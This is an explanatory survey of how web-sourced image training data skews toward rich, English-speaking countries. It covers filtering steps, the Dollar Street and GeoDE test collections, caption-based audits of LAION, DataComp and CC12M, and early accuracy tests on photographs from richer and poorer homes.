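# Geographic and economic skew in image training data and its effect on model judgment

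## How image models learn from web pictures, and how the skew is measured

Image models are programs that name, describe or rate what is in pictures. Most learn from photographs that developers collect from the web together with nearby text, and those photographs come disproportionately from a few rich countries. Geographic skew is a mismatch between the share of a dataset's images that come from a place and that place's share of people, or of the things pictured. Economic skew is the same mismatch across levels of household or national income.

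Discussions of the subject often conflate three claims: that the data are skewed, that models do worse on pictures from some settings, and that the skew is the reason. Each claim needs its own evidence. A skewed dataset may not reduce a model's accuracy. A model may also do badly on pictures from poor homes for reasons other than their scarcity in the training data, such as darker pictures or test labels that fit them badly.

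### Learning from pairs

Image models learn from image-text pairs, each made up of a web image and the caption or alt-text found beside it. Alt-text is a short description that a web page's creator can attach to an image, mainly for screen readers and search engines. A vision-language model (VLM) takes in both images and text, and the most important type here is the contrastive model. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP, and later contrastive models followed its approach. Google's SigLIP is a widely used successor.

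A contrastive model has two parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. After scaling both lists to length one, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products gives a similarity score between −1 and 1. Training raises the score of a picture with its own caption and lowers its score with other pictures' captions. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, write SigLIP's training objective as

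$$L = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log\left(1+\exp\left(z_{ij}(-t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)\right)\right)$$

Here $B$ is the batch of pairs in one training step, $x_i$ is the list for picture $i$, and $y_j$ is the list for caption $j$. The value of $z_{ij}$ is +1 when the caption belongs to the picture and −1 when it does not, and $t$ and $b$ are numbers that the model adjusts as it learns. The penalty shrinks as the score rises for a true pair and as it falls for a false one. A batch of about 16,000 pairs gives about 256 million combinations, of which only about 16,000 are true. The model learns a word such as "stove" from the pictures that appeared with it, since no one supplies a definition.

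Zero-shot classification uses the same score to choose the label whose text lies closest to the image, with no training on that particular task. A tester writes each candidate label into a template such as "A photo of a {label}", encodes the resulting text and picks the label with the highest score. Suppose the test pictures show an electric range in a Danish kitchen and a clay charcoal stove in a Burundian one. The scores below are invented but realistic in size.

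| Candidate label | Danish range | Burundian stove |
|---|---|---|
| stove | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| fireplace | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| flowerpot | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The model labels the Danish picture correctly but labels the Burundian one a fireplace, by a margin of 0.02. These results depend a good deal on how the test is set up. If "fireplace" weren't on the list, the same scores would give the right label for both pictures. Some studies also count an answer as correct if the true label is among the model's top five, which is a much easier test.

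### From a kitchen to a training set

One possible explanation for the charcoal stove's low score is that few pictures like it reach a training set. The first obstacle is that somebody has to put the picture online, and some households have no internet access. People everywhere also post what is exciting or likely to draw attention (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023, *GeoDE*), so ordinary kitchens are scarce on the web.

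A photo published on a local news site can still be left out of a training dataset. Most open datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and their builders keep only images with alt-text. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) cite a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text. Captioning habits may well differ between countries, but Hong and colleagues judged that infeasible to check at this scale. The image also has to download successfully. For *DataComp*, a benchmark for building image-text datasets, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) found about 88 billion candidate pairs, tried to download about 40 billion and got 16.8 billion. They then removed unsafe material and near-copies of test images, and sampled the rest to get a pool of 12.8 billion.

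The next step in many pipelines is English filtering, which keeps only pairs with English captions. A photograph captioned in Kirundi, Burundi's main language, is removed at this step. The CLIP paper reports that keeping only photographs with English titles or descriptions cut one collection from 100 million to 15 million. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the non-English share of the web at about half and reports that SigLIP 2, a newer version of SigLIP, still draws 90% of its data from English. The MetaCLIP 2 recipe drops the filter and curates each language separately. Language is only a rough proxy for place, since an English filter keeps a Nigerian newspaper's pictures and removes a Swedish one's.

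Even an English caption may not match the builders' list of concepts. For CLIP, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI searched for text matching any of roughly 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 image-caption pairs for each. The queries came from English-language sources, so a caption that gives a stove only its local name may match nothing. The cap makes word frequencies more even but doesn't control whose stoves are kept. If two million captions contain "stove", each has a 1% chance of being selected. *HyperCLIP* (2024) used a stricter filter, which required captions to be in English and contain a category name from ImageNet, a hand-labelled picture collection long used as the field's standard test.

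Quality filtering is the last step and usually removes the most images. An existing model, often CLIP itself, scores how well each image matches its caption, and the builders discard pairs with low scores. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a public dataset of the same name, which excludes English pairs scoring below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. This filter removed around 90% of 50 billion images. Much of what it removed was useless, such as images with filenames in place of captions. But it would also remove a pair scoring 0.23, as the Burundian stove did with its correct label, so the older model's gaps carry over into the new dataset.

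In the DataComp pool, Hong and colleagues found that 48% of English pairs passed such a filter, compared with 30% of all pairs, which implies about 20% for the other languages together. They add that a difference in pass rates does not prove that place or language caused it, since some sites write better captions. To choose a filter, Gadre and colleagues train a model on each filtered set and average its results over 38 tests. A filter can therefore have the best average even if its model does worse on pictures from poor homes.

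### From encoders to assistants

*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) describes the dominant design for assistants that take in pictures, in which developers use a small connector to attach a pretrained image encoder, often CLIP's or SigLIP's, to a language model. The encoder turns the picture into a grid of number lists called visual tokens, and the connector converts them into a form the language model can use. These assistants seldom classify pictures by comparing a handful of labels. If the developers leave the encoder and language model unchanged, the connector determines what visual information reaches the language model, as *MS-Resampler* (2026) notes. Contrastive encoders still perform well, and versions of SigLIP 2 took the top places in the encoder comparison in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

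A weakness in the encoder can therefore carry over to the assistant, but it doesn't always. Developers can also keep training the encoder along with the language model, train an encoder from scratch, or use no encoder. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compares these options. The language model may also guess correctly from context what the encoder represents poorly. A result about CLIP is a reason to test an assistant, but it doesn't establish how the assistant will perform.

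### Dollar Street and GeoDE

Dollar Street is one of two photograph collections that recur in these tests. It began as a website made by the Swedish foundation Gapminder to show how people live at different income levels. Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues turned it into a research dataset of 38,479 images from 404 homes in 63 countries, described in *The Dollar Street Dataset* (2022). Professional and volunteer photographers took the pictures, spending up to a day in each home and working through a list of up to 289 topics. Some later papers wrongly describe the households as uploading their own pictures. Families received no payment.

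The "income" attached to each picture is actually consumption. Gapminder estimated each household's consumption, including home-grown food, from its members' own reports, then divided by the number of adults or their equivalent and adjusted for local prices. The results range from about $27 to $19,671 a month. *Predicting Economic Welfare with Images on Wealth* (2022) explains that consumption tracks a family's long-term living standard better than a month's earnings do, because families save and borrow. These estimates still depend on what people remember and are willing to tell a visitor.

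The labels are a bigger problem for measuring accuracy. Each topic names a function, and the picture shows whatever serves that function in that home. If a family cleans its teeth by hand, a picture of a hand can carry the label "toothbrush". *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) cites a straw mat labelled "bed", and adds a second label for the object shown. Without that second label, a model that correctly answers "straw mat" is marked wrong. Such cases are probably more common in poorer homes, which would inflate the income gap (accuracy on images from the richest households minus accuracy on images from the poorest). Other topics, such as "next big thing I plan to buy", have no visual answer, and researchers usually remove them. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues matched 96 topics to ImageNet categories, which left 21,536 pictures, and later studies have reused that subset.

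Dollar Street can show whether a model's accuracy changes with household income. It is much less useful for comparing countries, because it has 4,704 images from India but only 45 from Canada, and its 404 homes in 63 countries average about six per country. Pictures from one kitchen share the same light, walls and photographer, so a hundred of them provide far less information than a hundred independent observations. The dataset's *Supplementary Materials* (2022) acknowledge that its creators cannot easily check whether the sample is representative.

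For GeoDE, Ramaswamy and colleagues commissioned 61,940 pictures of 40 object types, balanced across six world regions, through Appen, a company that recruits online workers. More than 4,500 paid workers took new photographs under rules that required one well-lit, unobstructed object filling at least a quarter of the frame. Those rules remove much of the variation in picture quality that complicates results on Dollar Street, and the labels are cleaner because workers photographed a named object. One of the English-trained SigLIP models that Pouget and colleagues tested scored about 49% on Dollar Street and 92% on GeoDE, and neither score should be taken as its accuracy on household goods worldwide.

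GeoDE also has limitations. It records no household income, and the workers who took its pictures needed a phone and an account with Appen. Most of the African pictures come from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. Its creators picked object types that they expected to look different from region to region, so its regional gaps are not averages over all objects. Early submissions of stove pictures were few, and the organisers clarified the definition to "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction", which, read literally, excludes the Burundian charcoal stove.

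GeoDE records region but not income, so it cannot separate "non-Western" from "low-income", which studies often treat as interchangeable. Japan is rich and non-Western. A wealthy family in Lagos may cook on the same range as one in Copenhagen, and a poor family in Romania may not. *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (2024) keeps the variables apart by grouping Dollar Street pictures by household income and, separately, countries by their World Bank income class. Finding out which variable matters requires comparing rich and poor homes within one country, or homes with similar incomes in different countries. Dollar Street has six homes per country, so it can support only rough versions of either comparison.

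### Naming, interpreting and judging

Both collections were designed mainly for object recognition, which means naming the things in a picture. Scene interpretation is the further step of identifying the setting or activity, such as a kitchen or people around a stove preparing a wedding meal. *Digital Divides in Scene Recognition* (2024) tests a simple form of scene interpretation on 1,193 Dollar Street pictures of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms. A normative judgment is a verdict that something shown is acceptable, offensive, safe, well kept or good, for example that the kitchen is dirty or unfit for children.

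A model can fail at one of these tasks without failing at the others. If it mistakes the stove for an open fire, it may go on to call the room dangerous, and then better recognition would help. But it can also name every object correctly, understand the meal and still judge the kitchen by the standards of a Danish kitchen. Recognition usually has a correct answer, and interpretation often has one that local people know, but to test a normative judgment, the tester must first decide whose norms count. A model's trouble recognizing objects from poor homes is therefore weak evidence that its judgments about those homes are biased.

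### What each kind of evidence can establish

A dataset audit counts what is in a collection or what a filter removes from it. It can show that the data is skewed and at which step the skew grows, but its proxies for location are imperfect. For example, a website's internet address may only reveal where its owner rents a server. An audit does not measure the accuracy of a model trained on the data.

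Researchers compare accuracy by running a finished model on pictures from different settings. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023), for example, uses four income bands of roughly equal size. Such a comparison can show that the model does worse in some settings, but not why, because pictures from richer and poorer homes differ in many ways at once.

In a labelled-difference study, annotators record how images of the same object differ. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) used annotators to compare about 14,000 Dollar Street images with "prototypical" images of the same object on sixteen factors. This method can link errors to visible features, but the link is only a correlation. The prototypes were also the images that an existing model classified correctly with the most confidence, so the standard of what is typical may itself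 reflect the skew.

Only a training experiment tests the causal claim directly. Pouget and colleagues trained SigLIP models on English-only and worldwide data from the same source, using the same amount of computation and running each version three times. Any consistent difference in results must then come from the data. Since an English filter changes both the languages and the pictures, they also trained on the worldwide pictures with captions machine-translated into English. Such an experiment measures the effect of one change to the data on one type of model. The rest of the gap could come from other causes or from skew that remains after the change.

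Judgment tests compare a model's verdicts with those of people from different places, and can show whose norms the verdicts match. They cannot by themselves show that a mismatch came from pictures, since it may have come from text or from a company's later training. User reports establish less but are sometimes more useful, because they show that a failure happened outside the laboratory and how it harmed someone. They do not show how often a failure occurs and rarely identify its cause, but they can reveal a type of failure that no researcher had thought to test.

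## Audits of where training images come from

Most web images have no record of where they come from, so auditors who count a dataset's pictures by country rely on indirect clues, mainly photographers' location tags and place names in captions. The counts vary considerably depending on which clue they use.

### Early counts from location data

Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, examined ImageNet and Open Images, a Google collection of links to about 9 million openly licensed pictures. They could assign a country to about 2 million of the Open Images pictures, using text around the images and data from the sites that hosted them. Just over 32% of these came from the United States, and six countries in North America and Europe accounted for 60%. China accounted for 1% and India for 2%, although each had about 18% of the world's people. In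 ImageNet, about 45% of the pictures they could place came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India.

Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that the 2 million pictures they could locate may differ from the 7 million they could not. But the United States would be overrepresented even if none of the unlocated pictures came from there, because the roughly 640,000 located American pictures make up about 7% of the whole collection, while the country has a little over 4% of the world's people. The Chinese figure is less certain, since many of the unlocated pictures could be from China.

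In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues mapped the locations of pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr in ImageNet, Open Images and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They compared these maps with one of world population density. Africa, India, China and Southeast Asia had far fewer pictures than their populations would suggest. The maps show this pattern but don't give counts. The paper is better known for its accuracy tests on pictures from rich and poor homes.

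DeVries and colleagues attribute part of the skew to searching the web with lists of English nouns. Like CLIP's English queries, these searches can miss things captioned only by a local name. The team also searched Flickr for the same nouns in English and Hindi and got visibly different pictures, though they show selected examples and do not measure the difference.

Search engines may add to the problem, because they adapt results to the query's language and location. In *Dataset Diversity*, Mandal, Leavy and Little (2021) scraped Google's results for five occupations, using nine pairs of a language and a region where people speak it. Searching for "CEO" in Arabic from the United Arab Emirates brought up noticeably different people than searching in English from the United Kingdom. They also note that ImageNet's builders translated their queries only into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

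### Whose pictures of Africa

In *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) studied Flickr's photographs of 54 African countries because so many datasets draw on the site. They searched for each country's name, with and without the word "people", and collected data on photographs from 2004 to 2022. About 1.5 million had a geotag, which records where the picture was taken. They also paired four African countries with European ones of similar population.

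| African country | Geotagged photos | European country | Geotagged photos | European lead, geotagged | European lead, all photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 7,303 | Switzerland | 129,518 | 18 times | 10 times |
| Central African Republic | 2,954 | Finland | 119,901 | 41 times | 26 times |
| Lesotho | 5,121 | Slovenia | 86,630 | 17 times | 9 times |
| Djibouti | 5,179 | Cyprus | 77,826 | 15 times | 10 times |

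The last two columns differ because a smaller proportion of the African results had geotags (14% for Sierra Leone, compared with 24% for Switzerland). An audit that counts only geotagged pictures therefore tends to exaggerate the gap, although it is large either way.

Searching by country name also produces errors. Only 4,934 of the 7,303 geotagged pictures returned for "Sierra Leone" had coordinates inside the country. For "Chad", which is also a man's name, 55% of the geotagged results came from the United States and 5% from Chad.

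Naggita and colleagues then examined whether locals or visitors took the pictures, by comparing geotags with the home locations in Flickr users' profiles. In a sample of 2,000 pictures per country, visitors took about 2.7 pictures for every one taken by a local in Sierra Leone and about 4.4 in Djibouti, compared with 0.7 in Switzerland and about 0.5 in Finland and Cyprus. The contrast is less clear in the full collections, where visitors took more pictures than locals in Switzerland too, by 1.4 to one, although the ratio for Sierra Leone also rises, to 4.3. Profile locations can also mislead, since an emigrant visiting home counts as a visitor.

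Many of the photographs came from tourist destinations. Victoria Falls accounted for 44% of those with coordinates in Zimbabwe, and Kasane, a safari town, accounted for 33% of those in Botswana. A model trained on such pictures learns mostly what tourists photograph in Botswana.

The sampled pictures from African and European countries showed similar kinds of scene. Crowd workers labelled about 78% of the African pictures and 79% of the European ones as outdoors, and 90% of both as in public places. Pictures of African household objects are scarce because there are few African pictures in total. If a tenth of geotagged pictures show a private home, Sierra Leone has about 700 such pictures over 18 years and Switzerland has about 13,000.

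Naggita and colleagues also matched the pictures to estimates of local wealth, which were available for 49 of the countries. Most countries' pictures came from areas of middling wealth, and the poorest areas supplied the fewest. Madagascar was one of the exceptions, with many pictures from poor areas along main roads near national parks. The estimates describe the area around the camera, so a picture of a tourist lodge in a poor district counts as coming from a poor district.

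### Reading countries from captions

Image-caption pairs in web-scale training sets seldom have geotags, so in *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used the captions to locate the images. For each of 20 common things, including houses, kitchens, roads, lakes, flags and wedding dresses, they drew up to a million English pairs from three datasets. These were Re-LAION2B-en, the English part of a re-release of LAION-5B with unsafe material removed; DataComp1B, from the DataComp project; and CC12M, a Google collection of about 12 million pairs.

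Their method, which they call extract-retrieve-predict, has three steps. Take one of their example captions, "Four Bedroom House In Ntinda For Rent".

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, picks out the place name, "Ntinda".
2. A program retrieves the ten closest matches from GeoNames, a public database of place names, along with their countries.
3. Gemini reads the caption again with these matches in view and names a country, or answers "no" if it cannot. Ntinda is a suburb of Kampala, so the answer should be Uganda.

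The model's use of context matters because many names are ambiguous. "Cambridge" could be in England or Massachusetts, and "Buffalo" could be a city or an animal.

Basu and colleagues tested the method on three sets of text. Precision is the share of assigned countries that are correct, and recall is the share of identifiable countries that the method finds. Each cell below gives precision, then recall.

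| Test set | Matching names against a database | Gemini alone | Extract-retrieve-predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 LAION captions with hand-written country labels | 0.90 / 0.28 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.91 / 0.93 |
| About 57,000 captions with a GeoNames place swapped in | 0.24 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.83 | 0.97 / 0.91 |
| 1,665 Wikipedia sentences on ten countries with low GDP | 0.13 / 0.81 | 0.95 / 0.91 | 0.95 / 0.91 |

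Most of the improvement over name matching comes from the language model. The database lookup helps mainly with obscure places, where it raises recall from 0.83 to 0.91. These scores are good enough for comparing continents, but less reliable for ranking the smallest countries. About one assignment in eleven was wrong on real captions, and a few errors can outnumber the true pictures of a country that rarely appears. The third test set is also easier than real data, since Wikipedia sentences are much tidier than alt-text.

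Basu and colleagues instruct Gemini to answer "no" when a caption names only a continent or a vague region such as the Caribbean, which may lower Africa's count. Naggita and colleagues found that "Africa" was among the most frequent tags on their African photographs. If caption writers also often give the location only as "Africa", but rarely only as "Europe", the method discards more African pictures than European ones. Basu and colleagues do not estimate the size of this effect.

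A picture with "house" in its caption may be a portrait of the people who live there. Basu and colleagues trained a classifier to remove pictures that don't show the object. They paid crowd workers to label about 600 images for each of the 20 objects, sampled across 17 world regions and four national income groups. Three workers labeled each image, and pairs of workers agreed 83.6% of the time. The classifier takes CLIP's image embeddings as input. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.88, compared with 0.69 for CLIP's zero-shot answers.

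As with quality filtering, CLIP's own gaps may carry over into the count. If the classifier misses kitchens in poor homes, the count for poor countries will be too low. Sampling across income groups should reduce this risk. The paper also reports scores for five countries left out of the classifier's training (China, Chile, New Zealand, the Philippines and Spain). In these countries, the score fell only from 0.93 to 0.88 for kitchens but from 0.93 to 0.75 for toilets, and none of the five is a low-income country.

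### Which countries the captions name

Across the three English datasets, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48.0% of the pictures with an identifiable country. Africa accounts for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. The table shows each continent's percentage share, averaged over the 20 objects, next to its approximate share of world population. Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean count as North America.

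| Continent | Re-LAION2B-en | DataComp1B | CC12M | World population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 8 |
| Europe | 30.8 | 39.2 | 28.6 | 9 |
| Asia | 16.7 | 17.4 | 22.0 | 59 |
| Oceania | 4.4 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 1 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 19 |
| South America | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 5 |

The top fifteen countries in each dataset supply 77.2% of the located pictures in Re-LAION2B-en, 74.0% in DataComp1B and 70.8% in CC12M, and twelve countries are in the top fifteen of all three. Switching between these English datasets therefore does little to change which countries a model's training images come from.

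Each continent's share varies widely by object. In Re-LAION2B-en, Asia supplies 39.6% of the located jewellery images, more than any other continent, and Europe supplies 60.8% of the house images. The skew is especially strong for kitchens, with Africa supplying 1.7% and South America 0.2%. The sample contained more than 200 times as many kitchen images from the United States (30,818) as from Morocco (144), though the US population is only about nine times Morocco's.

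Basu and colleagues find that the number of pictures from a country correlates strongly with its gross domestic product (GDP), at an average of 0.82 across the datasets. In Re-LAION2B-en, the correlation is 0.84 with GDP, compared with 0.22 with GDP per capita, 0.26 with population and 0.34 with the number of internet users.

GDP measures the size of a country's whole economy, so India has a high GDP although most Indians have modest incomes, and Luxembourg has a small GDP although its residents are rich. Basu and colleagues write that wealthier countries tend to appear more often, which is right if "wealthier" means having a bigger economy. But the correlation with GDP is only weak evidence that countries with poorer people are missing, and it provides no evidence about which households within a country appear.

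### A second count of the same datasets

A single correlation can depend heavily on a few very large countries, such as the United States. A further audit, *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, October 2026), provides a check on this. It examined five image-text collections, including DataComp1B and CC12M, by matching captions and other text against a fixed list of 3,413 names. A country gets four points for its name, three for a word such as "Japanese" and two for a city, and the audit assigns each image to the country with the most points.

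They took logarithms of the country shares, which limits the influence of the largest countries, and left out countries with fewer than a million people. The link to the size of the economy still held, with an average correlation of 0.78 with a country's share of world GDP. GDP share alone accounted for 61% of the variation between countries, compared with 25% for population and 21% for GDP per capita. Adding GDP per capita raised the 61% by less than one percentage point. Some of the samples were small, though. In RedCaps, a collection from the discussion site Reddit, Canada, China and Germany each appeared only twice.

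The two audits disagree sharply about the United States. Nayeem and Rafiei put it at 13.6% of DataComp1B and 10.0% of CC12M, far below what the 48.0% for three countries would suggest. They searched whole captions, while Basu and colleagues looked at 20 objects, which may explain part of the difference. Nayeem and Rafiei's list of names probably explains more, because it covers countries, capitals and selected cities, and Americans seem to name their towns and states more readily than their country. A caption about a kitchen in Ohio matches nothing on the list, whereas Gemini assigns it to the United States. In Basu and colleagues' own test on real captions, name matching found only 28% of the countries it should have found. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) counts country names in an earlier LAION dataset and ranks the United States only third overall, though first among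 pictures that show a person.

Name matching can also produce spurious results. Nayeem and Rafiei found that Iceland ranked first in CC12M, with 10.2%. They suggest that repeated content from the same websites may be the cause. But their list of country names also includes German ones, and the German name for Iceland is "Island", so their program may have counted English captions about islands.

The methods give much more similar results for broad regions. Europe, North America and Oceania, where about 17% of the world's people live, together supply between 61% and 77% of the images with an identified location in Nayeem and Rafiei's five collections, and between 72% and 78% in Basu and colleagues' three.

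### Comparing a dataset with the world

Population is a natural yardstick for houses but a poor one for beaches, since a landlocked country shouldn't have any. Basu and colleagues therefore compare each country's share of the pictures of an object with its share of the real thing. For country $c$ and object $e$, the representation ratio is

$$R_{c,e}=\frac{\text{share of images of } e \text{ that come from } c}{\text{share of the world's } e \text{ found in } c}$$

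A ratio of 1 means the dataset matches the world. Basu and colleagues call a country overrepresented at 1.5 or more and underrepresented below 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Suppose a country has 2% of the world's houses and supplies 0.8% of the house pictures. Its ratio is 0.8/2 = 0.4, so it is underrepresented and would need about two thirds more pictures to reach the cut-off. The cut-off is a choice. Basu and colleagues adapted the measure from work on language models that used 3 instead of 1.5, and under that rule a country with a ratio of 0.4 would not count as underrepresented, because 0.4 is above 1/3.

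Real-world figures were found for eight of the 20 objects. In Re-LAION2B-en, an average of 33.8% of countries are underrepresented and 32.4% are overrepresented. The United States is consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti are often underrepresented. For houses, 47.5% of countries are underrepresented and 14.5% are overrepresented. These percentages give every country equal weight, so Tuvalu counts as much as India, and they don't measure how many people live in the underrepresented countries.

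The house figures are the most convincing because their baseline is the number of households in each country. The other baselines are rough substitutes. Mountains are compared with a country's average elevation, jewellery with the value of its jewellery exports, and cars with its vehicles per person, which does not give the number of cars in the country. Mountains have the highest proportion of underrepresented countries, 56.2%, but this may result as much from the baseline as from the dataset.

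### Captions in other languages

Basu and colleagues also sampled Spanish, Japanese, Greek and Hindi captions from the multilingual part of Re-LAION and translated them into English with a translation model before analyzing them. Each language adds pictures from the places where people speak it. South America supplies 26.4% of the located pictures with Spanish captions, compared with 1.6% of those with English captions. Asia supplies 70.4% of those with Japanese captions and 92.6% of those with Hindi captions.

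This supports the idea that English filtering removes whole regions, but adding languages replaces one geographic concentration with several others. Africa's share is between 1.0% and 3.8% in all four languages, which is unsurprising since none is widely spoken there. Captions in Swahili, Amharic, Arabic or French might do more for Africa, though the study did not test them. Some languages also have few captions to add. Basu and colleagues dropped any object with fewer than 1,000 captions in a language, and Hindi, one of the world's most widely spoken languages, had enough for only five of the 20 objects, which did not include kitchens.

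Nayeem and Rafiei ran a similar comparison on a dataset of Wikipedia images, with equal samples in French, German, Spanish and Japanese. The American share fell from 20.0% in English to 8.5%, but the world's ten largest economies still supplied 53.5% of the located pictures. They chose four languages of rich or large economies, so the test could not show what happens when a dataset adds languages from poorer countries.

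### Number and variety of pictures

A country could have many pictures that all look alike. To measure variety, Basu and colleagues use the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly distinct images a collection contains. They compare every picture with every other, put the similarities in a table, divide the table by the number of pictures and compute its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which describe how the similarity is spread out. The score is

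$$V=\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

A hundred copies of one photograph score 1, and a hundred completely dissimilar photographs score 100. Ten different photographs with ten copies of each score 10.

Countries with more pictures tend to have more varied ones, but the link is only moderate, with an average rank correlation of 0.54 in Re-LAION2B-en and 0.67 in DataComp1B. Mexico, for example, has fewer pictures of roads than Norway (274 against 715), but they are more varied, with a variety score of 14.0 against 8.8. The Norwegian pictures mostly show roads through scenery, while the Mexican ones include more cars and people and often have captions that mention police and migrants.

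A high score can still reflect a skewed view of a country. Some of Mexico's variety, for example, seems to come from news coverage of trouble. The measure also leaves out any country with 100 or fewer pictures of an object, so it misses the countries with the fewest pictures. It compares pictures using CLIP, which may rate unfamiliar scenes as more alike than they are.

Basu and colleagues next examined Stable Diffusion v1.3, a 2022 image generator trained only on the English part of LAION. For each object and country, they generated 250 images with prompts such as "photo of a car in India" and compared them with real pictures from the dataset. They measured realism, the proportion of generated images that closely resemble some real picture, and coverage, the proportion of real pictures that closely resemble some generated image.

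The model's pictures scored moderate to high on realism but close to zero on coverage, meaning that they were plausible but repeated a narrow range. By the Vendi score, the real pictures were on average 2.7 times as varied. The Indian cars it generated tended to look old and battered, although the real pictures of Indian cars varied widely. This was much less of a problem for American cars.

Coverage was near zero on every continent, including the ones with the most training pictures, so scarcity cannot be the main cause, and the low coverage does not show that geographic skew harmed the model. The short prompts may be part of the explanation, since real captions describe more varied scenes, even though Basu and colleagues limited the comparison to captions of ten tokens (words or parts of words) or fewer. The Indian cars are more informative, because the dataset contained varied pictures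 and the model still produced a stereotype. This suggests that adding more pictures of a country may not be enough. But the observation comes from selected examples, and the researchers did not train a second model on different data for comparison.

### What captions leave out

The most serious weakness of caption-based audits is that most captions name no place. The share without one is 55.1% in Re-LAION2B-en, 57.6% in DataComp1B and 58.0% in CC12M. In Re-LAION2B-en, only 16.8% of hotel captions lack a place, because hotels advertise their location, compared with 83.0% of kitchen captions and 84.8% of living room captions. The audits are therefore least informative about the insides of homes, the settings that Dollar Street tests.

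Africa supplies 1.7% of the Re-LAION2B-en kitchens that the method could place, but its share of all the kitchens depends on where the unplaced ones are. If none of the unplaced kitchens were African, Africa's share would be about 0.3%. If 10% of them were, it would be about 8.6%. The second case seems unlikely given how scarce African pictures are elsewhere, but the captions can't rule it out. People may also leave the location out of a caption when it seems obvious to their readers. In that case, the unplaced kitchens would be mostly American or European, and the real skew would be worse than the measured one.

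Auditors cannot yet rely on the pictures themselves to determine where they were taken. Basu and colleagues tried GeoCLIP, a model that predicts coordinates from an image, and it identified the right country for 20% of kitchens and the right continent for 50%. They judged the strongest commercial models too expensive to run at this scale. They also had no reliable way to check such predictions, since the datasets do not record where the pictures were taken.

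A place named in a caption may not be where the photo was taken. For example, the paper treats a caption for a wooden framed American flag as naming a location, but someone could have photographed that product anywhere. A photo that was taken in Kenya may be the work of a visitor, as Naggita and colleagues found for much of Flickr. Sampling captions that contain "house" will also miss homes that people describe as huts or compounds, which are probably more common in poor rural areas.

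None of these audits records the income of the households in the pictures. A luxury hotel in Nairobi and a one-room home there both count as Kenya. The evidence for geographic skew is therefore much stronger than the evidence for economic skew. Poor households are probably scarce in these datasets, given who has internet access and where visitors go, but caption counts do not measure household income.

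Basu and colleagues have released their code and samples of the located pictures, so builders of other datasets can repeat the count. Outsiders cannot repeat it for models with private training data, such as OpenAI's DALL·E and Google's Imagen. Basu and colleagues think it reasonable to expect some overlap between private and public datasets, because companies probably collect and filter images in similar ways, but they say it is unclear how far their findings apply to private ones.

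## Accuracy on photographs from richer and poorer homes

Accuracy tests on photographs of known origin can show whether a model recognises a Moroccan kitchen less reliably than an American one, which counting captions can't. The best-known tests date from before 2025, so their figures are for models that developers have since replaced.

### Measures of disparity

Average accuracy depends on the mix of homes in the test set. Suppose a model names the object correctly in 62% of pictures from rich homes and 30% of pictures from poor ones. If 90% of the test pictures come from rich homes, its average accuracy is 0.9 × 62 + 0.1 × 30 = 58.8%. If the pictures are split evenly, its average accuracy is 46%.

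The income gap here is 62 − 30 = 32 percentage points. The ratio of the poor-home score to the rich-home score is 0.48, where 1 would mean equal accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest score of any group, here 30%. A newer model can be fairer by one of these measures but not by another. In the table, Model A is the model just described and Model B is an invented successor.

| | Model A | Model B |
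|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, rich homes | 62% | 80% |
| Accuracy, poor homes (worst group) | 30% | 42% |
| Income gap | 32 points | 38 points |
| Ratio of poor-home to rich-home accuracy | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Ratio of poor-home to rich-home errors | 1.8 | 2.9 |

Model B is more accurate than Model A on photographs from both richer and poorer homes, but the gap between the two groups is wider. Its ratio of accuracies is closer to 1, while its ratio of error rates is further from 1. A very weak model tends to have a small gap because it recognises little in any home. For a blind person who uses an app to identify things at home, accuracy on the worst-served group probably matters most.

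### Tests from 2017 to 2023

Shankar and colleagues counted the pictures in ImageNet and Open Images, then tested a classifier trained on each dataset. They asked crowd workers in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of given categories from a community the workers identified with. Separately, they gathered pictures of people from 15 countries. For each picture they recorded the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label.

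Both classifiers gave the label "bridegroom" a much lower likelihood on the Hyderabad workers' pictures of bridegrooms than on the standard test pictures. The ImageNet classifier often labelled these men "chain mail", a kind of armour. In the pictures sorted by country, the likelihoods for American bridegrooms clustered at the high end, while those for Ethiopian and Pakistani bridegrooms were spread widely. Some other categories showed little difference between countries.

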